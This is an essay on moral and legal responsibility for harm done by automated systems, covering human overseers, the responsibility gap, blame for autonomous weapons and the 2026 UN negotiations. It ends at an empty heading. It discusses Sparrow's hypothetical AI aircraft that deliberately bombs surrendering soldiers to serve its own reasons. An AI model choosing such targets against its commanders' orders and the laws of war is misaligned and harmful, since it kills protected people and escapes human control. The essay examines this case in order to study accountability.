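# Is it fair to hold a human overseer responsible for a machine that others chose to use?

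## What fair blame requires, and why an overseer's lack of choice matters

Organisations that automate a task often keep a person to oversee the machine. A doctor countersigns the software's reading of a scan, an official confirms an algorithm's proposed decision, or a driver sits at the wheel of a car that mostly steers itself. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop an automated system, whatever their job title. The adopter is the person or body that decides to use the system, and is usually someone else, such as a hospital board, a ministry or an employer. When the system does harm, the overseer is the person closest to it, and is often blamed, dismissed or prosecuted. Whether that is fair is a moral question, although courts and legislatures have had to answer versions of it, and the best ideas for thinking about it come from older work on responsibility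 and punishment.

In an invented case, Ruth packs medicines on the night shift at a warehouse that supplies hospitals. Management bought a system that matches each order to a drug and a strength, and her supervisor told her to approve every match on a screen before a robot packs it. She approves about four hundred a night. Just after four one morning, she approves a vial ten times stronger than the order. A nurse injects it, and the patient spends three weeks in intensive care. Is Ruth responsible for the harm, given that nobody asked her whether the warehouse should have the system?

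### What "responsible" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a laboratory scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is only causally responsible, because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, a rightful candidate for anger or punishment. Even before anything breaks, she has a third kind of responsibility, the duty her job gives her to keep the room safe. Ruth is causally responsible for the injury, since the vial would have stayed on the shelf without her approval, and her job gave her a duty to check. Neither fact settles whether she is blameworthy, meaning a fitting target of blame because she was at fault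 and has no justification or excuse.

In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff (2009) places a stage, which he calls answerability, between causing a harm and deserving blame for it. A driver who hits a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation, and it would be wrong to walk off without giving one, even if the cause was a child in the road or a sudden failure in well-kept steering. The driver becomes liable only if they give no explanation or an inadequate one, such as that they swerved to avoid a snail or had neglected the steering for years. Duff is writing about liability to blame and conviction, but damages and dismissal are similar burdens. He argues that, morally, people must answer even for harms they cause by accident and without fault, and that they are presumed to be at fault until they show otherwise.

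An overseer will find this harder than the driver does. Ruth can describe what was on her screen, but she cannot say why the system matched the wrong vial, and the logs that might clear her belong to the company. It is fair to ask her to answer for the error only if someone gives her the means to do so.

The burdens that may follow blame need their own justification. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, denies that a person's blameworthiness by itself makes it good for that person to suffer. Legislatures also sometimes put burdens on people whom nobody thinks are at fault, which is called strict liability. One of Duff's examples is the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters, which a person can commit with no way of knowing it. He thinks such convictions are unjust because a conviction condemns the person. His objection is much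 weaker against a rule that makes a business pay for the damage its machinery does, since the business can be made to pay without anyone being condemned.

Overseers can also have forward-looking duties. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares the people who build and run automated systems to parents, who apologise for a child's behaviour and clean up after it even though they didn't do it themselves. Goetze says developers, and the employees who deploy and maintain a system, should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and repair what they can. So it may be fair to ask Ruth to tell the patient's family what she saw and to help redesign the check, but unfair to sack her. Even these milder duties can be pushed too far down an organisation, though. If a packer who had no say in the purchase apologises, the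 people who made that decision may be able to keep quiet.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Blame in the full sense usually requires that a person could have affected the outcome in the relevant way (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what was at stake (the knowledge condition). Duff illustrates both with a Ming vase in a hallway. A guest lacks control if a running child shoves him into the vase, and lacks knowledge if he opens a door onto it a minute after somebody put it there. A guest who was merely careless has neither excuse, even if he never saw the vase, because he should have looked.

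Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither condition is met when machines learn. He starts from the rule for ordinary machines. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a candle's user can't expect to have to manage explosions. The operating manual, whether written or merely understood, divides responsibility between user and manufacturer, and an operator who runs a machine within its specification "signals her acceptance" of responsibility for what it does.

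Matthias then removes the operator's control in stages. A technician steers a Mars rover by radio through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible. In the next case, the rover steers itself and learns from its own camera which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If it falls, the operator has given no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the mistaken estimate rested on data the rover gathered after landing. Matthias extends this argument to learning machines in general. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules, and a system that keeps learning by trial and error has to make errors to improve. Neither maker nor operator can predict or control the particular failure, so it would be unjust to hold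 either responsible for it. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone ought to be responsible for the harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

In his view, adding a human check does not help. Supervision fails when the machine has better information than its supervisor, as a radar-based flight control system does, or when it handles too many variables too fast, as when it runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. He considers having an expert verify every result of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, but dismisses the idea in a footnote because nobody would need the machine if there were an expert to spare for each one. He overlooks that adopters have found it profitable to keep the expert and use the machine to speed up her work, since she can approve hundreds of outputs in the time she would need to produce a few dozen.

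The argument covers particular failures and little else. The makers of the cancer program could not predict which healthy patients it would classify as ill, but they knew it would misclassify some because they had designed it to err on that side. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without advertising its dangers. Whoever decides to use a system with a known tendency to err controls that decision, and often knows enough to make it well or badly. Matthias also treats the person who decides to run the machine and the person who stands beside it as a single operator. It makes some sense to say that such an operator accepts responsibility by switching the machine on, but Ruth did not switch anything on.

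*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) sorts replies to Matthias into four camps. Pessimists, such as Robert Sparrow writing on autonomous weapons, think the responsibility gap is real and unsolved. Solutionists think it can be closed but disagree about how. Some would set a tolerable level of risk and count the remaining harms as accidents. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is no less to blame for the wrongs she does commit. Other solutionists would have a person accept responsibility beforehand, spread it over everyone in the enterprise or, in a less common view, hold the machine itself responsible. Trivialisers deny that there is much of a problem. Köhler, for instance, likens an autonomous machine to a trained dog, an instrument whose use we already know how to judge. Differentialists think the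 one name covers several gaps. They distinguish the lack of a culprit from the lack of an official who can explain a decision to the public, and a remedy for either may not fix the other.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose holding users responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, so a user who sets it to pursue his goals lends it his own freedom and is responsible for what it does. In a warehouse, responsibility then depends on who counts as the user, because Ruth operates the screen but the goals are the company's.

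Lauwaert and Oimann argue that autonomous systems need not leave a responsibility gap, which they distinguish from uncertainty about who is responsible for what. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out lights that might have helped. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out what each was responsible for. Ruth's case is closer to the ferry than to the rover. Many people made decisions about that system, and she is the easiest of them to find. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator in this position, who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled.

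### What a choice is worth

Control and knowledge concern the moment of failure. They leave out how a person came to be in that position, which is often an overseer's main grievance. H. L. A. Hart and Scanlon both explain, from different starting points, why this should matter when assigning blame.

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart asked why criminal courts excuse people who act by mistake, by accident or under threat. One traditional answer is that punishment requires wickedness. Hart replied that many offences, such as breaches of a state transport monopoly, involve no obvious wickedness, yet it is still unjust to punish someone who commits one by accident. Jeremy Bentham answered that punishing people who have these excuses causes suffering for no benefit, since the threat of punishment could not have stopped them. Hart objected that punishing them might still deter others,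 including those who hope to fake an excuse. Anyone who grounds excuses in deterrence must therefore be ready to drop them whenever punishing people despite their excuses would deter better.

Hart proposes thinking of the law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what penalties a course of action will bring and then decide. Excuses make those penalties predictable. Without them, he points out, a person could go to jail for accidentally colliding with a stranger, and nobody could plan around that. He compares excuses to the rules that invalidate a will or contract signed by mistake or under coercion, because the document doesn't represent what the signer chose. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, quotes Hart's formula that those we punish should have had the normal capacities for doing what the law requires, and "a fair opportunity to exercise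 these capacities". A fair opportunity is a real chance to avoid the burden without unbearable hardship.

Hart was writing about punishment by the state, and Gardner questions that restriction. A private lawsuit can hurt a person more than a prosecution for the same wrong, so if fairness requires a chance to avoid a fine, it seems to require a chance to avoid damages too. Overseers can also be dismissed or lose a professional licence, and it is hard to see why the principle should apply only in criminal courts. Compensation does differ in one respect, because the patient has already suffered a loss and somebody has to bear it. But that is a reason to look for whoever is best placed to bear it, who will seldom be a packer paid night rates.

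Scanlon begins with why people value having a choice. Ordering from a menu makes him more likely to enjoy his dinner. Picking an anniversary present himself gives it a meaning it wouldn't have if someone else had picked it. And denying someone a choice that other adults normally get marks that person as less than competent. These benefits depend on the conditions under which people choose. A menu is of little use to a diner who is drunk or can't read the language. People can therefore reasonably demand that their institutions make outcomes depend on their choices and give them decent conditions for choosing.

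Scanlon's test case is a town whose officials must dig up hazardous waste. Some of the chemicals will escape whatever they do. They fence the sites, wet down the load, move it when few people are about, and send out warnings by post, radio and sound truck. One man never hears of it and goes for his usual walk. A curious woman hears the warnings, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Both suffer lung damage. It is natural to think that she, unlike him, gave up her right to complain by choosing to go in. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, describes an ordinary judgement behind this thought, that we have stronger reason to prevent harm that people cannot avoid by choosing well than harm that they can.

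Scanlon agrees that the two victims differ but rejects the explanation. He thinks that having the choice, under good conditions and with plenty of protection, counts against the woman, and that consciously making it adds nothing. He supports this with the example of another resident, who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man made no conscious choice, but he has no more complaint than she has, provided the officials did enough to warn and protect him. A person may also choose quite voluntarily and still have a good complaint, because whoever set up the choice owed her a better one.

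If the adopter takes the officials' place, the equivalents of the fences and warnings are training, staffing, the design of the screen and the seconds allowed for each approval. Whether an overseer can complain of a burden then depends on whether those were enough. If anything, the comparison is too favourable to the adopter, because the townspeople could avoid the danger by staying indoors, while Ruth's job requires her to be exposed to it. Scanlon accepts that there is a limit to the expense people must go to in protecting others, but an organisation that automates to save money is badly placed to plead expense when asked to spend part of the saving on the overseer's working conditions.

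In Scanlon's scheme, to blame a person is to judge how she governed her own conduct, above all whether she gave other people's claims the attention they could reasonably require of her. An overseer's lack of choice about the machine therefore mainly affects what burdens others may impose on her, and only indirectly whether she did wrong. It matters most when the burden is punishment, because deliberately inflicting a harm is usually harder to justify than failing to prevent one.

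### Three choices, and a guard who had only one of them

An overseer can have no say in whether a machine is adopted and still choose to accept the job of watching it, because these are separate decisions. Whether to act when a failure occurs is a third decision.

Ruth had no part in the decision to adopt the machine. Whether she accepted the job of overseeing it is less clear, since she was hired to pack medicines and the machine came later. Suppose a colleague joined after the spring and signed a contract that makes each packer responsible for whatever she approves. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, discusses a computer user who clicks "Agree" on unread terms and then wonders whether he has signed away half his income to Bill Gates. Scanlon thinks terms can bind someone who did not read them if he should reasonably have understood what he was agreeing to, but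 that higher stakes demand more than a click. A clause that makes a packer responsible for every dosing error, when she could not have guessed she would make four hundred approvals a night, is uncomfortably close to the Gates clause. She must also be in a financial position to refuse. Hart conceded that excuses meant to protect choice may be useless to people too poor to use them, and he was prepared to consider gross economic necessity as a further excuse.

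The remaining question is whether Ruth had a real opportunity at ten past four in the morning. Two well-known human weaknesses bear on it. Automation complacency is the loss of attention that comes from passively watching a system that usually works, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little scrutiny. Neither automatically excuses her, because people can be at fault for what they fail to notice. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* describes Hart as grounding responsibility for negligence in the capacity to have done otherwise. On that test, a lapse in Ruth's attention is not enough to blame her. An ordinary person must also have been able to stay attentive at that pace and hour, after tens of thousands of correct matches.

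A person can sometimes be responsible for a later failure because of an earlier choice, which is known as tracing. Duff mentions the offence of being found drunk in a highway, which a man can be guilty of even if police officers carried him there. Duff says convicting him is unjust unless he was carried there only because he had voluntarily got drunk. If Ruth had stayed up for two days at a party before her shift, her mistake might trace back to that choice. It could not trace back to the purchase of the system, because she did not make that decision.

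How much does an overseer's lack of choice excuse? Suppose an automated system controls the valves at an army fuel depot, and a guard sits beside it with a stop switch. On one night, a valve sticks open, a clear alarm sounds, and the switch works. On another night, a valve also sticks open, but no alarm sounds and the switch doesn't work. Both times, burning fuel reaches a neighbouring workshop and injures two people. The guard may be the officer who bought the system, taking a turn at the desk, or a conscript who chose neither the system nor the post.

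| | Clear alarm, working switch, guard ignores it | No alarm, dead switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer who chose the system** | At fault for ignoring the alarm, and for the purchase if it was careless | Not at fault for failing to stop the fire; still at fault for the purchase if it was careless |
| **Conscript who did not** | At fault for ignoring the alarm | Not at fault; owes an account of what he saw |

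The conscript who hears the alarm, knows what it means and carries on with his card game has done wrong. He had no say over the machine or the posting, but he had a switch within reach, and he owed the people in the workshop the same attention a volunteer would have. His lack of choice does affect what the army owes him and what it can fairly demand of him afterwards. An army that forces a man into a post owes him training, rest and equipment that works. Even if it has provided these, it would struggle to justify charging him for the fuel, though disciplining him for ignoring the alarm is easier to defend. The officer is not to blame for the night's failure, because his switch was dead, but that doesn't make his earlier decision any better or worse.

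Most real overseers fall between the columns. The alarm may have sounded falsely forty times that week, the switch may take eight seconds when the harm takes five, or, as in Ruth's case, the warning may have been a figure on a screen that looked much like the four hundred others. Judging overseers fairly means asking the same questions each time. Did the overseer choose the machine, the job, or only what to do when something went wrong? What could they know and do at that moment, with the time, attention and authority they had? Who gained from the machine, and so could have paid for better protection? Did others then impose a demand for an explanation, blame, dismissal, damages or prison on the overseer?

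## The commander of an autonomous weapon

An officer who orders an autonomous weapon into battle has chosen to use it. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that it may still be unfair to hold the officer responsible for what the weapon then does. If he is right, choosing to use a machine does not always make someone responsible for the harm it causes. One might then expect someone who chose neither the system nor his post, like the conscript at the fuel depot, to have an even better excuse.

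Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. The machine does this deliberately, with no targeting error or confusion in its orders. It has reasons, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners or to frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

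The case concerns a kind of machine that did not exist in 2007. Sparrow thought the missiles of the time, which could find their own way to a target, raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. An autonomous weapon in his stronger sense acts on reasons that depend on its own internal states, which it revises as it learns, so its behaviour is neither fully predictable nor random. He also assumes that if an autonomous agent's action stems from its own ends, no one else is responsible for it. In a note he calls this an oversimplification, because others may share responsibility for the circumstances in which the agent acts. The best replies to him develop that exception.

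### Who could stand trial

Sparrow's argument depends on the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the people it kills. He counts this among the rules of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct within a war. He says that killing enemies when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. Without someone to prosecute, the laws of war also lose much of their force. He accepts that wars involve some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

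It is fair to blame the programmers, the most obvious candidates, only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who sent it into battle anyway took on the responsibility. And a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left home. He relies on the same premise about control and foresight as Matthias.

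Putting the machine itself on trial makes little sense either. In Sparrow's view, being guilty of a crime means being a fitting target of punishment, and he assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and if they would owe it compensation on learning that it was innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If one did, it would be a person, and sending it to war would risk a life just as sending a soldier does.

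### The officer and the stray shell

That leaves the officer who gave the order. Sparrow says armies that want these weapons prefer to hold him responsible, and that they have a precedent in artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and a commander accepts that risk when he decides to fire. If a shell kills someone he did not mean to kill, he is responsible for having fired it.

Sparrow grants that the analogy may be close enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he thinks it fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, which a stray shell does not do. Treating the aircraft like the shell also implies that greater autonomy makes a weapon less accurate, whereas armies buy smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often. For Sparrow, the aircraft differs from the shell because the officer's orders influence its decisions without determining them. The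 more the aircraft decides for itself, the greater the danger of punishing the officer for decisions he did not control, and at some point it stops being fair to hold him responsible at all.

Sparrow thinks child soldiers show that an agent can be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without being responsible itself. A child with a rifle makes real decisions that the adult giving the orders does not control. But the child does not fully understand the moral side of killing, so punishing the child would not be fitting. This is true even when the child is reliable, and a child assassin may be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain between tool and person in this way for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must therefore either hold no one responsible for its victims' deaths,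 which is unfair to the victims, or punish an officer for something he could not control, which is unfair to him.

This officer, however, chose to order the weapon's use. Sparrow objects to holding him responsible only because he lacked control over what came next. Yet when Sparrow clears the programmers, he says that people who knowingly send a fallible weapon into battle take on responsibility for its failures. That rule seems to apply to the officer even when the weapon fails by deciding badly instead of flying badly. He also seems to have had what Hart called a fair opportunity, since he could have avoided the burden by keeping the aircraft on the ground. Champagne and Tonkens go further and suggest that an officer could close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility in advance.

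Officers differ in how much choice they have about using an autonomous weapon. A general who has read the test reports and has piloted aircraft available is fully answerable for choosing the autonomous weapon instead. A lieutenant whose troops are under fire, and whose army has issued her no alternative, has much less choice about launching it. Her government is the main adopter of the weapon, so it has more to answer for than she does.

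### The pilot behind the display

Sparrow considers whether human approval of every attack would solve the problem. The manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme to build a partly robotic ground force, assured him by email that people would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow thinks such a rule would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he doubts it would last. Air combat may be too fast for a human to make the decision, enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its overseer, and weapons that need permission to attack are at a disadvantage against weapons that don't.

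Sparrow adds that a version of the problem arises even when people make the final decision, and gives the example of a fighter pilot. The sensors on a modern fighter produce more information than a pilot can easily sort through in the time available. Software interprets it and displays moving icons that indicate what each object probably is, whether it is friend or foe, how great a threat it poses and where it is heading. The pilot then decides whether to fire. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the information is wrong, but does not answer it.

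The pilot is more like Ruth, the warehouse packer, than the officer is. Her air force chose the display and her commander chose the mission. She decides only whether to fire, but she has more control over that than the officer had over the bombing, because no missile leaves the aircraft until she presses the button. However, she lacks knowledge she needs for that decision. The officer could ask beforehand how often his weapon made mistakes and decide whether to take the risk. The pilot may know that one icon in a thousand is wrong, but she can't tell from that whether this one is, and she may have no other way to find out in time.

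The artillery rule therefore fits her badly. A gunner accepts the known inaccuracy of a gun, whereas the pilot accepts a display's description of the sky, which other people have arranged for her to rely on. She could refuse to fire at anything she had not identified by eye, but if the icon was right, the enemy might kill her while she looked. An alternative that dangerous is not a fair opportunity. She would be at fault if she had ignored a warning that the system was misreading friendly aircraft that week, or had fired while someone on the radio was telling her to stop. Without a fault of that kind, she owes investigators an honest account of what she saw and did. The harder questions are for the people who tested the display, installed it and wrote the rules for trusting it.

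Like the guard whose stop switch was dead, the pilot would be excused for the failure itself even if she had chosen the system. Her lack of choice matters when we ask whether an earlier decision makes her responsible. If the officer says he could not control the bombing, we can still judge his decision to launch, whereas the pilot who says she could not have known made no earlier decision for us to judge.

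### Tolerable failures

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that Sparrow's gap could arise for robots in war, starting from his own analogy. They accept that such gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, and if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Unlike Sparrow's officer, Kony wanted unjust killings, but Simpson and Müller think this makes no difference, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent to do it. A car owner who lets a learner drive alone is similarly negligent, even without wanting a crash.

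They seem right about a robot that its users know to be unready. Negligence is harder to find if the robot has passed every reasonable test. For failures of ordinary engineered systems, including robots less autonomous than Sparrow's, Simpson and Müller use a tolerance level. This is how reliable a system has to be, given what greater reliability would cost and who would suffer from a failure. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if the bridge meets its standard and falls in a flood that engineers expect once in three hundred years, nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

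On this model, governments must set and enforce a standard for autonomous weapons, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapons only within the approved conditions. A commander who ignores those conditions is to blame for the deaths that follow, but one who respects them may not be, even if the weapon attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants, as in Simpson and Müller's example. Someone may still owe the victims compensation, and Simpson and Müller compare this to the malaria drug Mefloquine, whose makers may have to compensate the few patients it causes to hallucinate even though they were right to sell it.

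The civilians could object that they did not agree to the risk, and that the benefit seems to go to the soldiers who can stay out of danger. Simpson and Müller agree that saving lives overall is not enough to justify the risk, and they explain why with a comparison from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. One policy halves the risk for everyone, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but it is unfair to a million people because it achieves this by raising their risk fivefold, to 1 in 100,000.

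Simpson and Müller then add a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, leaving 10 expected deaths. The result is unequal, but everyone is safer than before. They think autonomous weapons have a similar effect if the weapons endanger civilians less than human troops would, because the soldiers' risk disappears and the civilians' risk falls. They also require the remaining risk to be as low as technology allows.

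Sparrow's later article *Robots and Respect* indicates how he would reply. He says the right standard for protecting civilians is arguably perfection. An army cannot excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other forces kill three. He also distrusts appeals to what civilians would prefer. People who would rather face robots than frightened, badly trained soldiers are choosing between two threats, and Sparrow regards their consent as in many ways coerced.

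The demand for perfection is not very convincing against Simpson and Müller, who defend only failures that remain after everyone has taken proper care. The point about coercion is better. Simpson and Müller liken the civilians to villagers who are safer living below a dam that might burst than they were in a valley that used to flood. The council that built the dam did not cause the floods, but an army that sends robots in place of soldiers is the source of the danger from both. Comparing the robots with human troops is fair only if the army would have been entitled to send human troops.

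For an officer, this approach at least offers a rule he can follow. Low-ranking soldiers may have more protection from blame. Simpson and Müller suggest in a note that those who launch the weapons on legitimate orders might be justified, not merely excused, even if deploying the weapons were wrong. They admit this is controversial.

### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and argues that the commander has enough of it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound controls that bombing. If she instead sends the weapon to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate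 targets it finds, she does not control whether it bombs a particular lorry, because in a slightly different situation it might have picked another target or none. But she does control the risk, meaning the broader outcome that the weapon goes out and may bomb something.

Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Since the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue. A rescue commander sends rangers on what everyone knows is a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. Drawing on Duff's idea of answerability, Himmelreich argues that she must answer for taking the risk, and perhaps apologise, but is to blame only if she decided carelessly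 or recklessly.

The broader outcome, however, is little more than the launch itself, after which the weapon bombs something or nothing. Controlling the risk just means choosing whether to take it, and Himmelreich says in a note that his claim covers only commanders who can choose whether to deploy the weapon. It does not cover an operator who has to launch on command, or the pilot, who did not decide to put the display in her aircraft.

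Sparrow could reply that Himmelreich has changed the case. Himmelreich's drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, whereas Sparrow's aircraft bombs them knowingly. A commander who accepts the risk of mistakes has not obviously accepted the risk of deliberate murder. But this reply works only for machines that make decisions in a demanding sense. In his later article, Sparrow suspects that his argument about responsibility depends on a richer notion of autonomy than the one that article uses, and he allows that some weapons then in development would have no agency and would just carry out their commanders' intentions.

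Sparrow could also say that the dead soldiers' relatives want to know why these men died, and that an officer who answers only for a risk can't tell them. That is true, but the relatives of someone killed by a stray shell get no better answer, and Sparrow does not condemn artillery for it. The question of whether people are responsible for the results of the risks they take is much older than autonomous weapons. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate about responsibility gaps maps onto old debates in the theory of responsibility.

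International criminal law holds a superior responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) describes the legal scholar Neha Jain's account of how this doctrine might apply to autonomous weapons. It could cover an officer who learns that a weapon is attacking prisoners and leaves it in the air. It is harder to apply when a machine does something unprecedented, because a reasonable commander might not have foreseen it. Courts could hold that every commander foresees some risk of a machine going wrong, but Danaher notes that armies might then become reluctant to use or develop the weapons.

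### Leaving the gap open

Most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them, but Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks we should sometimes welcome them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which a person cannot meet one obligation without failing another. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, for example, still feels obliged to the other. People can pretend there is no conflict, make the choice and live with it, or delegate it. Delegating usually just moves the distress to someone else, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material. A machine feels no distress, so letting it decide can spare people the burden, provided they don't then look for a human to blame for the result.

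One objection is that whoever delegates the decision remains responsible for what the machine does. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless, and that in tragic cases it was often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome to begin with. A social insurance fund could compensate people for serious and unexpected harms without making any individual liable.

Sparrow would probably say that this abandons the victims, because it relieves the officer by leaving no one to answer for the soldiers' deaths, and money does not give their relatives anyone to question. He would be right about his own case. Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices, and bombing men who had surrendered was a crime that no serious obligation supported. The argument would apply better to a weapon that had to weigh a likely civilian death against an urgent military need. Even then, Sparrow would want a person to give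 the reasons for that death.

Danaher also warns that when nobody is sure who is responsible for a machine's failure, people may blame a scapegoat, and he cites Elish's work on moral crumple zones. This warning applies to the pilot whether or not the choice was tragic. Punishing her would not give the relatives a true explanation, because she doesn't know why the icon was wrong either, and it would help the air force avoid explaining why it trusted the display. If she took reasonable care, it is better to blame nobody than to blame her. The relatives can still demand an explanation from the air force and compensation from the state.

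### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 on a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument. A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

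The experts had adopted a set of possible elements by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, described them at a preparatory meeting. According to its automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the elements require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and include measures on responsibility and accountability. A draft from the spring was more specific. It stated the principle that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, and mentioned a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the principle in a statement that March. At the September meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, so the adopted wording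 may differ from the draft.

A principle like the one in the draft rules out blaming the machine, but leaves open which human should be responsible. A chain of command can run from a defence minister to the operator at a console. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Russia wants each state to decide what form human control should take. Unless the new instrument is more specific, a state could comply by naming the operator as the responsible human, even if the operator had no chance to see the target or refuse the job.

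## The officer who accepts responsibility in advance

When a state names an officer as the responsible human, it makes that choice for him. Holding him responsible might be fairer if he had agreed to it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) base a proposal on the officer's agreement in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They accept Sparrow's case against blaming the programmer or the machine, but think he gave too little thought to an officer who volunteers to take responsibility.

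### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of very high rank, such as a president or a general, sign what they call a "blank check". Before any autonomous weapon goes into action, she agrees to take the blame and the punishment for whatever the weapons do, including things nobody foresaw. She also gets the praise if they do well. This agreement may be her only connection to a particular killing. Champagne and Tonkens compare that connection to the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people have agreed on it. They admit that scapegoating works the same way, but they think the signer differs from a scapegoat because she gives informed consent. She volunteers rather than being chosen by others, knows what she is signing, and gets the prestige of high office in return.

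Champagne and Tonkens do not recommend using such weapons. They say the army should not deploy them if nobody will sign. They expect a president who could be punished for a robot's crimes to examine the robot carefully first. They also suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, because enough refusals might end the weapons' development.

They make several concessions that help most overseers more than the proposal itself does. They still think it is unfair simply to assign responsibility to a commanding officer. Someone who is forced to sign is not liable, and whoever forced her is arguably responsible for what the machines do. Soldiers at the front could record that they are unwilling to use the machines and so do not accept any of the responsibility. Suppose a sergeant orders the conscript at the fuel depot to sign a form accepting responsibility for the valves. On these terms,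 his signature does not make him liable, and the army may have made its own position worse by demanding it.

It is less clear how freely the general consents. Champagne and Tonkens want acceptance of blame to be a non-negotiable condition of holding the top post. That seems fair to a presidential candidate, since nobody has to be president. But a colonel with twenty-five years' service, whose next promotion now carries that condition, can refuse only by giving up the career she has worked for. Her consent counts for less than the candidate's, even though nobody has forced her.

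In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would allow an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility beforehand for any of its actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit" and propose institutional safeguards to go with it.

### Kiener's two dilemmas

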